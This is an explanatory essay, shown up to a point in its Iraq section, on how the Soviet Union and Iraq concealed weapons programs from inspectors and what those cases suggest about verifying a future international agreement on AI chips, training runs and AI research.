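# How states hid weapons programs from inspectors, and what this teaches about verifying AI agreements

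## What weapons inspectors check and what an AI agreement would require

Arms control verification means finding out whether states keep their agreements about weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. A state can do some of this without permission, for example by photographing another's territory from orbit. The rest depends on the inspected state giving outsiders access to its buildings and records.

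Researchers have begun to ask whether states could check an agreement on artificial intelligence in the same way. No such agreement exists yet, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats one as something states may need in future. The best evidence about cheating therefore comes from weapons programs that governments hid and others later uncovered. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons inside institutes of a civilian agency, Biopreparat. Iraq concealed several weapons programs from UN inspectors in the 1990s. Syria built a disguised nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, and Iran built a uranium enrichment plant at Fordow without telling the inspectors who were already visiting its other sites.

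### Declarations, correctness and completeness

Inspection usually starts with a declaration, which is a state's own account of what it holds and where. Under the nuclear treaties, states report the amount and location of all the nuclear material on their territory (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). A declared site is one that a state has reported and opened to monitoring, while an undeclared site is one that it should have reported but did not.

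A verifier checks whether a declaration is correct (everything in it is true) and complete (it includes everything it should). Suppose a state declares a hundred drums of uranium in a warehouse. If inspectors count, weigh and test the drums and find that ten hold sand, the declaration is incorrect. If all hundred drums are genuine but the state has hidden another twenty in a shed on an army base, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

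Correctness is easier to check than completeness, because inspectors know where to go. They can seal containers, install cameras and draw up a material balance, which compares what the state acquired with what it can show it used, destroyed or still holds. Completeness is harder to check because undeclared sites or material could be anywhere in the country, and an inspector who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Hans Blix, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told its board in 1991 that no inspectorate could search a state's entire territory without information about where to look. In 1993, inspectors noticed an anomaly in North Korea's declaration, and satellite images from another government then showed them two sites that the declaration had left out.

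### What the law allowed in each case

Inspectors had very different powers in the four countries. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate and gave nobody the right to enter a Soviet institute. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), an account by the last UN inspection commission for Iraq, notes that the convention provides for no system of verification.

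Iraq was at the other extreme. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect its biological, chemical and longer-range missile capabilities and oversee their destruction. The IAEA handled the nuclear program. According to UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, including places Iraq had not declared. They could also copy records, interview people, take samples and photograph sites from the air. Iraq had just lost a war, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China volunteering for the same terms.

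Syria and Iran came under the ordinary nuclear rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities (IAEA 2022). Each state does so through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, based on a model the agency's board approved in 1972. For about twenty years inspectors applied these agreements mainly to declared material at declared sites. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert nuclear weapons program that Iraq had developed while the agency was inspecting the country. In 1995 the board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify that states' declarations are complete as well as correct (US Department of Energy 2021).

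The agency already had the legal authority to do this but few practical means. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997, supplied more of them. The IAEA's own overview of safeguards gives the main changes:

- States report on their whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment.
- Inspectors can visit places beyond the usual ones, in most cases on 24 hours' notice, and on as little as two hours' notice when they are already inspecting the same site.
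- Inspectors can take environmental samples beyond declared locations.

States must also describe and give the location of certain government-controlled research on the fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Of these provisions, this one comes closest to a rule about research itself.

The Protocol is optional. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) counts 134 countries with both agreements in force at the end of 2022. Neither Syria nor Iran was applying the Protocol when its hidden site became public, so the IAEA had only the older, weaker rights in both countries.

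### The terms inspectors use

National technical means are a state's own satellites, intercepts and other remote sensors for checking on another state. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 expressly authorized these means and forbade each side to interfere with the other's. International inspectorates have few such sensors of their own and depend on governments to share what they see.

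A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site where somebody suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request one at any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested one. The nearest equivalent in nuclear safeguards is the special inspection, which the IAEA can request when it finds a state's information and explanations inadequate.

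Governments worry that inspectors will learn secrets unrelated to the agreement they are checking. The usual solution is managed access, in which the two sides agree on limits that protect those secrets. For example, the host might cover equipment or log off its computers before the inspectors enter a room. The two sides argue, often during the visit, about how much the host can cover before the inspection stops being informative.

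Environmental sampling means collecting dust, soil or swipes from surfaces to find traces of past activity. Work with uranium sheds particles too small to see. A laboratory can tell from their composition what sort of processing produced them, sometimes long after the equipment has gone. An ordinary safeguards agreement allows inspectors to take samples wherever they already have access. Sampling across a wide area needs the approval of the IAEA's board, even under the Additional Protocol.

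### What an AI agreement could restrict

An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI very quickly by performing many operations at once. A data center is a building that houses many computers and the power supply, cooling and cabling they need. Large AI data centers contain many thousands of AI chips.

Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, they run data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps, such as writing code and running experiments, with little human direction.

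An agreement could target chips, training or the research that makes training more effective. Harack and colleagues argue for starting with chips, because a physical object is easier to control than data or an algorithm, which anyone can copy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cover all three in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that the political will for their draft does not exist. The draft is useful here because it sets specific numbers and deadlines, and a verifier can only check specific terms.

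Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, with a technical body to coordinate verification. Training would be limited by the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, abbreviated FLOP. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers would have to report their code and data beforehand. Smaller runs would need no permission. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10²³ FLOP.

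States would also have to declare their chips. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip) would have to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on a job, so three servers with eight H100s each in one building would exceed the limit. States would have 120 days to move their clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

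The figure of 16 is based partly on how much computing that many chips can do. An H100 working at half its top speed, in a low-precision number format, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed that number by accident.

That reasoning assumes that a cheat uses only one small cluster. Harack and colleagues deliberately make a more pessimistic assumption, that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. The draft would count those linked sites as a single cluster and forbid it, but inspectors would have to search for many small rooms instead of one large building.

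The draft's third target is research. It would ban or closely monitor work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and the development of better AI chips. Scher, in the 2026 paper, reserves the term restricted research for AI research that an agreement forbids, which is the more convenient usage. (The 2025 draft also applies the term to research that would stay legal under monitoring.)

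The text reuses several older inspection tools. States would promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means. Military and intelligence data centers could have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors, which is effectively managed access. Once a challenge inspection is approved, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But approval requires consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so as written, either could block an inspection of itself.

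### What a verifier would have to establish

Inspectors would have to check the chip register, like the uranium in the warehouse, for both correctness and completeness. To check that it is correct, they could visit a data center and count the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also lists remote video tours that the auditor directs, and short-notice requests that a user send chips back. To check that the register is complete, inspectors would need reason to be confident that no unregistered cluster exists anywhere in the country. The IAEA faced the same problem in Iraq before 1991 and failed to solve it.

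Even a perfect register would not show what the chips are doing. The same hardware can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and a finished computation leaves no particles for an inspector to swab. The draft therefore provides for continuous monitoring of declared clusters, for example by measuring power and network traffic or by rerunning a declared job to see whether the result matches. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data center computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

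Research may be even harder to verify. For human researchers, Scher and colleagues propose interviews, checks on who employs them, auditors inside selected organizations and protection for whistleblowers. None of these measures obviously applies to an AI research agent. Running an agent counts as inference, which the draft agreement generally permits, and its experiments may be training runs too small to need approval. The drafters thought it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They added that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. Less than a year later, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

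A verifier would also have to detect a violation early enough for other states to act on it. The time between detection and the violator reaching its goal, called the warning time, varied a good deal among the four historical cases.

| State | Activity | Years | Task it illustrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Biological weapons work behind the civilian agency Biopreparat | 1970s to 1992 | Recognizing weapons work inside civilian institutes |
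| Iraq | Chemical, biological, missile and nuclear programs under UN inspection | 1991 to 2003 | Reconstructing hidden programs from imports, documents and witnesses, and interpreting concealment |
| Syria | Nuclear reactor at al-Kibar | About 2001 to 2007 | Identifying a disguised building and proving what it was |
| Iran | Uranium enrichment plant at Fordow | About 2006 to 2009 | Finding an undeclared site in a country already under inspection |

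## Recognizing weapons work inside Soviet civilian institutes

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, quoted in the US State Department's (2025) report on arms control compliance, bans microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore grow the anthrax bacterium to make a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, even if the same people would do both in the same fermenter. A British draft of the treaty had also banned research and provided for verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to slides from CISSM, a center for security studies at the University of Maryland.

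An inspector therefore has to judge what the work is for, and may not be able to tell from the work itself. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* describes how Soviet military scientists made a harmless vaccine strain resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and the drugs together. Soviet weapons scientists also made anthrax resistant to antibiotics, but they did it so that the drugs would fail. One of their strains resisted ten antibiotics (Smithson 2025, *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*). The equipment is also ambiguous, as AI chips are, because the fermenters that grow germs for weapons also make medicines and dairy products.

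### Biopreparat and its cover stories

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s some officers thought nuclear weapons had made them pointless. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with friends in the Kremlin, argued that genetic engineering could produce much better germ weapons. Several former weapons scientists interviewed for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) thought Ovchinnikov had little personal interest in weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and a military program was the surest way to get money for it.

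The leadership approved a new program in a secret 1971 decree, signed the convention in 1972 and set up Biopreparat by another decree in 1973. Biopreparat was officially a civilian organization in the medical and microbiological industry, but the Ministry of Defense funded it, supervised it through the 15th Directorate and supplied most of its staff. A 1974 decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the country a real civilian program and made the secret one much easier to explain.

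Smithson puts the whole weapons program at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 people. Just under 40 of the facilities belonged to Biopreparat, and roughly 30,000 of its employees took part in weapons work. Many of its plants also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some for export. CISSM lists five main Biopreparat sites:

| Site | Main work | When outsiders got in |
|---|---|---|
| Obolensk | Bacteria | January 1991 and January 1994 |
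| Vector, at Koltsovo | Viruses | January 1991 |
| Leningrad | Peptides, and preparing microbes for use | January 1991 |
| Lyubuchany | The immune system and vaccines | January 1991 |
| Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan | Development and mass production | After the Soviet collapse |

Employees heard different accounts of their own institute depending on their clearance. Soviet officials called these accounts legends. The open legend was that the institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 percent of what it did. Employees with more access heard the closed legend, that the institute was developing defenses against biological attack. Only a small group learned officially that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance, according to CISSM.

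Many of the others guessed that they were working on weapons. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred former Soviet weapons scientists, describes newcomers who took what looked like ordinary research jobs and then learned they were not supposed to talk to people in the laboratory next door. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought only an infant could have failed to understand the work's purpose. But a guess is weak evidence, and scientists who had signed secrecy papers and worked under KGB surveillance had good reason to keep their guesses to themselves. If an inspector had picked Vector employees at random for interviews, nearly all of them could have said truthfully that nobody had told them of an offensive program.

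Military officers inside Biopreparat posed as civilians. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy chief, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that he carried two identity cards, one for a civilian employee and one showing a military rank (Alibek and Handelman 1999). Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses. The Soviet government told other countries in 1975 that it had no biological weapons. Iraq later disguised its al-Hakam plant in a similar way, presenting it as a producer of pesticide and animal feed.

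Satellites were of limited use against this kind of concealment. The buildings at Stepnogorsk contained ten four-story, 20,000-liter fermenters, but nothing visible from outside revealed them. Even the program's open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea left American analysts unsure. They had pictures from 1957 that were consistent with a biological test site, but a 1965 intelligence report did not conclude that it was one, partly because the test grids looked small and ill-defined compared with American ones. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the island only as a candidate test site.

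### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Compound 19, a military biological facility, stood upwind. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the outbreak to a clogged exhaust filter that was removed and not replaced before the machines ran for several hours. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true figure is uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

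Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat, and a district epidemiologist gave local hospital doctors this explanation about ten days after the accident. The authorities' actions did not fit this explanation well. They emptied a military hospital to take the patients, kept mourners away from the funerals, and bulldozed or repaved large parts of the military compound. The Defense Intelligence Agency had these details by March 1980 from four Soviet informants. The most important was a physician who had learned from other doctors that their patients' symptoms did not match anthrax caught from food or through the skin.

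Some Western scientists nevertheless found the Soviet account believable, partly because anthrax is a disease of livestock that people occasionally catch by eating infected animals. The timing also seemed to fit. Cases appeared from 4 April to 18 May, but inhaled anthrax was usually thought to cause illness within days (Alibek and Handelman give one to five). A single cloud therefore seemed a poor explanation for the cases in May, whereas a family could eat bad meat for weeks. Between 1986 and 1988 Pyotr Burgasov, a senior Soviet health official, presented the meat account to audiences in Geneva and the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on biological weapons, was among those who judged it plausible.

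American intelligence agencies were not especially persuasive on the other side. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, later said that their estimates of the Soviet program in the 1980s "went beyond the evidence too many times". They were right about the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak but probably overestimated how much anthrax was released. A 1986 Defense Intelligence Agency booklet put the release at 10 kilograms of dry anthrax, a hundred times the figure Smithson gives.

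After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson was able to visit the city to investigate, and he went in 1992 and 1993 with the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin and other colleagues. They started from an official list of the dead that the government had used to compensate families, then interviewed relatives, friends and survivors to find out where each victim had lived and worked in the first days of April 1979. Their 1994 paper in *Science*, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

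When the team mapped the victims' daytime locations, most fell in a narrow strip running about four kilometers south from the military compound to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown steadily in that direction on Monday, 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill, and on no other day that matched the timing of the illnesses. Several victims were reservists who lived outside the strip but had started a course at an army base inside it that Monday.

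Contaminated meat could not produce that map, because food spreads through shops and households, and its victims would not fall along the wind direction of a single day. Inhalation could also explain the late cases, since animal experiments had shown that inhaled spores can lie dormant in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease.

Autopsies supported the same conclusion. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue samples that the KGB never collected. In 1993 they and colleagues described 42 of the dead, whose chests showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

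The meat story had lasted for more than a decade, and refuting it properly required free access to the city and its people. The study showed that Compound 19, a military site, had released anthrax into the air, but it could not show what the civilian institutes of Biopreparat were doing.

### Pasechnik's defection and the debate in Moscow

That information came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute. He defected to Britain in October 1989, 16 years after Biopreparat was founded, and described a huge program that was using genetic engineering to develop new weapons. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later site visits, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Britain and the United States had already gathered a good deal of intelligence on the Soviet program by the mid-1980s, but that it took Pasechnik to make the case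 credible enough for senior politicians to act on.

Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal, and they argued about how much to admit. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts the dispute. The officials' memos survive because Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, kept copies. In December 1989 officials decided to keep blaming Sverdlovsk on natural causes. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed instead to say that the accident was under investigation and to offer the Americans some information. Five days later the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict the country's claims that it had never had such weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew the proposal the next day and apologized for "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

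On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev an account of the biological weapons program. Hoffman judges that even this account was misleading. When Alibek brought the Foreign Ministry a draft reply to the protest, Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov answered, "I know that none of what is written here is true." In August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze went into a meeting with the US secretary of state with talking points that read, "We have no biological weapons."

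How much Gorbachev knew about the program before May 1990 is disputed. Hoffman calls his role before that date unclear. Smithson, relying partly on Alibek, writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for the program in 1987. The dispute matters for verification because inspectors can put little trust in a head of government's assurance if lower officials are deceiving that leader too.

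The prospect of inspection had already changed the program by this time. In November 1986 the Politburo, expecting a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors into the country, set a timetable for destroying the biological stockpiles and the machines that filled bombs. The ministries obtained repeated extensions, but between 1989 and 1991 they removed the machines and destroyed the stockpiles, neither of which could have been explained by a civilian purpose. Advanced research continued because a laboratory could pass it off as civilian work.

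### The visits of January 1991

Gorbachev responded to the Western pressure by inviting American and British experts to Biopreparat sites. According to Smithson, the Politburo had approved visits only to places that staff had thoroughly cleaned beforehand, and Gorbachev stipulated in a separate document that weapons development and production should resume afterwards. The two sides then negotiated over team size, vaccinations, the length of each visit and which sites the team would see. The talks gave the hosts time to hide whatever they could move and memorize cover stories.

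In January 1991 the team visited the institutes at Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. It had picked them because Pasechnik knew them well, so the team could compare what it saw with an insider's detailed description.

At Obolensk the hosts cited quarantine rules and refused to open the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing aerosols (clouds of fine airborne particles). The two sides also argued over access to a separate chamber built to withstand explosions. The most serious incident began when technical staff at Koltsovo said they were working on smallpox and senior officials then contradicted them. The officials could not properly account for the presence of the virus or explain why researchers were studying viruses of the smallpox family in a chamber equipped for explosive dispersal.

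At Leningrad, the hosts said the aerosol chambers were for agricultural projects and the enclosed milling machines, which grind material to powder, were for salt. Kelly records that they also misrepresented the institute's research on plague.

Individually, these features proved little, since defensive researchers may also test aerosols and many industries grind powders. The poor fit between the equipment and the hosts' explanation counted against them. A vaccine maker has little need to know whether a virus survives an explosion, and grinding salt does not require a sealed machine. The visitors also saw much stricter biological containment than the described work required. Such containment is expensive and built into the structure, so the hosts could not remove it before the team arrived.

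Soviet experts made a return visit in December 1991, touring four American sites, including Pine Bluff in Arkansas and Fort Detrick in Maryland, which had belonged to the US program before President Nixon ended it in 1969. They saw dilapidated storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons, and claimed that the United States was keeping its program in reserve. Physical evidence can easily mislead, or be used to mislead, because equipment shows only what a site could do or once did. Establishing when it was last used and what it was for takes other evidence, such as records, samples and frank conversation. The visits to Soviet sites had produced little of that, because the Western team could not work with documents, the two sides quarreled over sampling, and discussions were stilted.

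### Alibek and the Trilateral Agreement

The Soviet Union dissolved while its experts were still touring the United States. In January 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the country had violated the convention, and in April he ordered the program closed. That autumn Alibek defected to the United States. Alibek had helped run all of Biopreparat, whereas Pasechnik had run one institute. Alibek had also been on the Soviet side during the visits and could confirm that the hosts had deceived their guests, both in how they prepared the sites and in what they said about them.

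American officials were slow to believe some of this. A US Army scientist dismissed Alibek's account of engineered microbes as "sheer fantasy". The debriefers assumed that no army would bother to improve a germ that was already deadly, and they began to accept the account only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined them. Sergei Popov, another weapons scientist who moved to the United States, waited eight years for intelligence officials to ask any questions, and then they asked little about Popov's own work.

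Some caution was reasonable, since defectors can be wrong or exaggerate. Alibek and Handelman describe a 1988 meeting in Moscow about loading anthrax onto SS-18 intercontinental missiles. But according to CISSM, Alibek did not mention such a weapon in his debriefings, and American intelligence does not believe it existed. The CIA and the Pentagon also thought that Alibek overstated how much agent the Soviet Union could produce. However, Americans who later visited Stepnogorsk were astonished by the capacity they found there, which gave his claims about production some support.

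In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Agreement. In the talks beforehand, Russia conceded that the offensive program had run from 1946 until March 1992. It agreed to open any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The three governments left the terms for visiting military sites to later negotiation, and those terms soon took up most of their attention.

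The process began badly in November 1992, when a Russian commission examined the Leningrad institute with American and British observers present. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong. In October 1993 and January 1994, Western teams visited plants at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk and returned to Obolensk. They were allowed to visit four sites, and Russia defined a site by its legal boundaries. Neighboring buildings that belonged to another organization counted as a separate site, so a team could enter them only by giving up another visit.

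Even so, the teams found large production lines in hardened buildings at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, along with aerosol chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. These findings contradicted the claim that the plants had done only peaceful work since 1975.

Russia insisted on visiting American and British sites in return, including private companies. The drug maker Pfizer worried so much about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit Russian visitors in February 1994. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but they turned the American pharmaceutical industry against biological inspections. That hostility contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft verification protocol for the convention.

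A visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went more smoothly. Russia suspected the firm of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. Government advisers helped Evans give the visitors enough access to show that it had never done forbidden work. The visit suggests that an inspection can clear a dual-use site if the host wants it cleared. Managed access worked at Evans because the firm explained whatever it did not show. Hosts at the Russian sites also restricted access, but nobody believed their explanations, so the restrictions themselves looked suspicious.

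The agreement collapsed over the military institutes. Britain and the United States gave Russia confidential accounts of their own former programs in April 1994. Russia gave a presentation on its past in October, but it fell far short of what they expected. Russian negotiators demanded agreement on detailed rules and definitions before anyone entered a military site, and asked for access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The Western governments had other business with Russia that looked more likely to succeed, and they stopped pressing. The Russian foreign minister wrote to the US secretary of state about the matter in April 1996 but received no reply, and the two sides held no further meetings.

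### What the visits could prove and what settled the matter

Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Western intelligence but produced no "smoking gun". The teams never found a filled weapon, and every site they saw in Russia could have been used for peaceful work. An observer with no other information could have left Obolensk or Leningrad with only strong suspicions.

The teams did have other information, which the visits let them check. Pasechnik had described particular rooms and machines at particular institutes. When the teams found what he had described, they had good reason to trust him about places they could not enter. They also learned from false explanations. If a host says that an aerosol chamber is for farming, and the visitors already know otherwise, they can infer that there is something to hide. All of this depended on people from inside the program, which is one reason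 proposals for verifying AI agreements include protection for whistleblowers.

Alibek, who had a wider view of the program, then gave testimony that matched Pasechnik's on the main points. Yeltsin's admission in 1992 removed most of the remaining doubt, but Zilinskas reports that since Vladimir Putin took power, Russia has maintained that the Soviet Union did only the defensive research that the convention allows. The internal papers that Katayev kept are harder to disavow, because officials wrote them in 1989 and 1990 only for one another. They show ministers discussing how to maintain a story that some of them knew to be false.

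### What is still unknown

No outside inspector has entered the three main military institutes, at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk) and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk). Biopreparat supplied them with research and a respectable front, but these institutes were more central to the program, and the Ministry of Defense made the decisions about weapons. The defectors came from the civilian side, so what they knew about the military institutes was mostly second-hand. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the top leadership made its decisions. Historians still do not know whom the Soviet military meant to attack with these weapons or in what kind of war.

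Russia has never fully accounted for the Soviet program and has criminalized disclosing information about it. The US government believes that the work never stopped. Arms Control Today (2005) reported a State Department finding that Russia still had an offensive program. The department cited Russia's refusal to provide information and the influential posts that former weapons officials still held. The State Department's April 2025 report goes further and concludes that Russia absorbed the Soviet program and developed it into one able to produce and deploy weapons. It points to multimillion-dollar renovations at the Sergiyev Posad institute that continued in 2024, and to Russia's yearly declarations that it has "nothing new to declare".

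The published evidence is too weak to establish that conclusion. New buildings and persistent secrecy fit an offensive program, but they also fit defensive research at an institute that has always been secret. The department may have better evidence that it cannot publish. Kelly wrote in 2002 that Western experts disagreed widely about whether the Russian program was active or dormant, and he thought it "remotely possible" that the program had ended. The department has the same difficulty with Iran, and concedes in the 2025 report that it still struggles to tell some permitted medical and defensive research from work that the convention prohibits.

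## Reconstructing Iraq's hidden programs from imports, documents and witnesses

UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger rights than the visitors to Biopreparat, but they still needed more than four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons.

Iraq's first declarations, in April 1991, were false. It reported some of its missiles and chemical weapons, denied having any biological weapons and left out its enrichment of uranium. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had not reported. Butler (1998), in *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council*, set what Iraq had declared beside what it later said it had kept back. (Butler, an Australian diplomat, headed UNSCOM at the time.)

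| Item | Declared in 1991 | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Chemical or biological missile warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Chemical weapons, filled and empty | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | All |

The missiles were mainly Scuds, which Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, and Al Husseins, which it had adapted from Scuds to fly farther.

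UNSCOM was supposed to oversee the destruction of these weapons, but Iraq did not tell it what had happened to them until March 1992. In 1997 Iraq said it had kept no written or visual record because it had not foreseen having to prove anything. UNSCOM thought the secrecy was meant to hide some of the weapons and how far the programs behind them had advanced.

When a state blows up its own missiles and buries the pieces without inspectors present, the inspectors have to find the fragments, work out how many missiles they came from and trust the state about the rest. Iraq abused that trust by declaring that it had destroyed 89 missiles, when UNSCOM later put the real number at 83, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 11 October. The extra six helped Iraq's totals add up without revealing the missile tests and home-built engines it wanted to hide.

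UNSCOM caught some false accounts with aerial photographs. Iraqi officials took inspectors to the places at Bismayah where they said they had destroyed missile launchers in July 1991. The inspectors marked the spots and checked them against aerial photographs from the time, which showed no destruction there. Iraq then changed the date to October. Butler complained that Iraq had coached its witnesses to support the July story until August 1997.

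Iraq also kept changing its account of al-Alam, a site near Tikrit. It said it had destroyed about 100 tonnes of material from its missile engine program there, but inspectors could account for only 12. Iraq then said it had dug up some of the debris in the spring of 1992 and melted it. Inspectors looked for the ingots from this and other melting operations, and could verify 50 tonnes of an estimated 200. Iraq next said that some of the metal had gone into rivers and canals. Any of this could have been true, and Butler acknowledged that some Iraqi accounts had proved accurate. But nobody could prove it by then, and the gaps still counted against Iraq in 2003.

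### Finding the uranium enrichment program

The nuclear program came to light first. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A bomb needs a much higher share, and raising that share is called enrichment. Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so they land in a different collector from the heavier ones. The method needs enormous magnets and a lot of electricity.

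In *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, describes how Iraq disguised its main enrichment plant at Tarmiya. The plant had no security fence because it stood inside a large military zone, and no visible power supply because its electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away. Western analysts took the lack of a fence and a visible power supply as signs that the plant was of little importance. Iraq had also bought the calutron magnets, 4.5 meters across, as crude castings from a European foundry and finished them at home, which made their purpose hard to guess.

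The first IAEA team, 34 people from 20 countries, began work on 15 May 1991, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). By then Iraq had razed a calutron test building at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research center, and covered the ground with earth. American analysts had images of large saucer-shaped objects in Iraq but could not identify them. The second team, which started on 22 June, had help from a human source who knew what the objects were.

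Iraq loaded several calutrons onto flatbed trucks and drove them from Tuwaitha to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. The inspectors glimpsed the load, but by the time the guards finally let them into the barracks, the trucks had gone. With the help of American satellites, UNSCOM's office in New York tracked the trucks to a military transport depot in Fallujah and told the team over a secure line. On 28 June the inspectors reached the depot just as the trucks were driving out. They followed and took photographs while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots over their heads. The IAEA reported that Iraq had moved the equipment despite the chief inspector's order that nothing leave either site before the inspection was over.

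The team concluded from the photographs and other evidence that Iraq had been enriching uranium electromagnetically without declaring it. Samples from Iraqi nuclear sites supported this conclusion. They contained traces of enriched uranium, even though, as Tucker reports, Iraq had painted floors and poured concrete at some of the sites to defeat sampling. But Iraq legally held enriched fuel for its research reactors, so a trace proved little unless its composition differed from the fuel's. Iraq had more difficulty explaining the truckloads of calutrons. Its officials said that the first ones inspectors saw were scientific instruments and that Tarmiya was a test site for electrical transformers.

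In July Iraq dropped these stories and admitted that it had enriched uranium. It laid the dismantled parts out in a field for inspection, as a photograph on exportcontrols.info shows. Iraq had planned a large program. Besides Tarmiya, it had a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat, according to Physics Today (1992), and a center for bomb design at al-Atheer.

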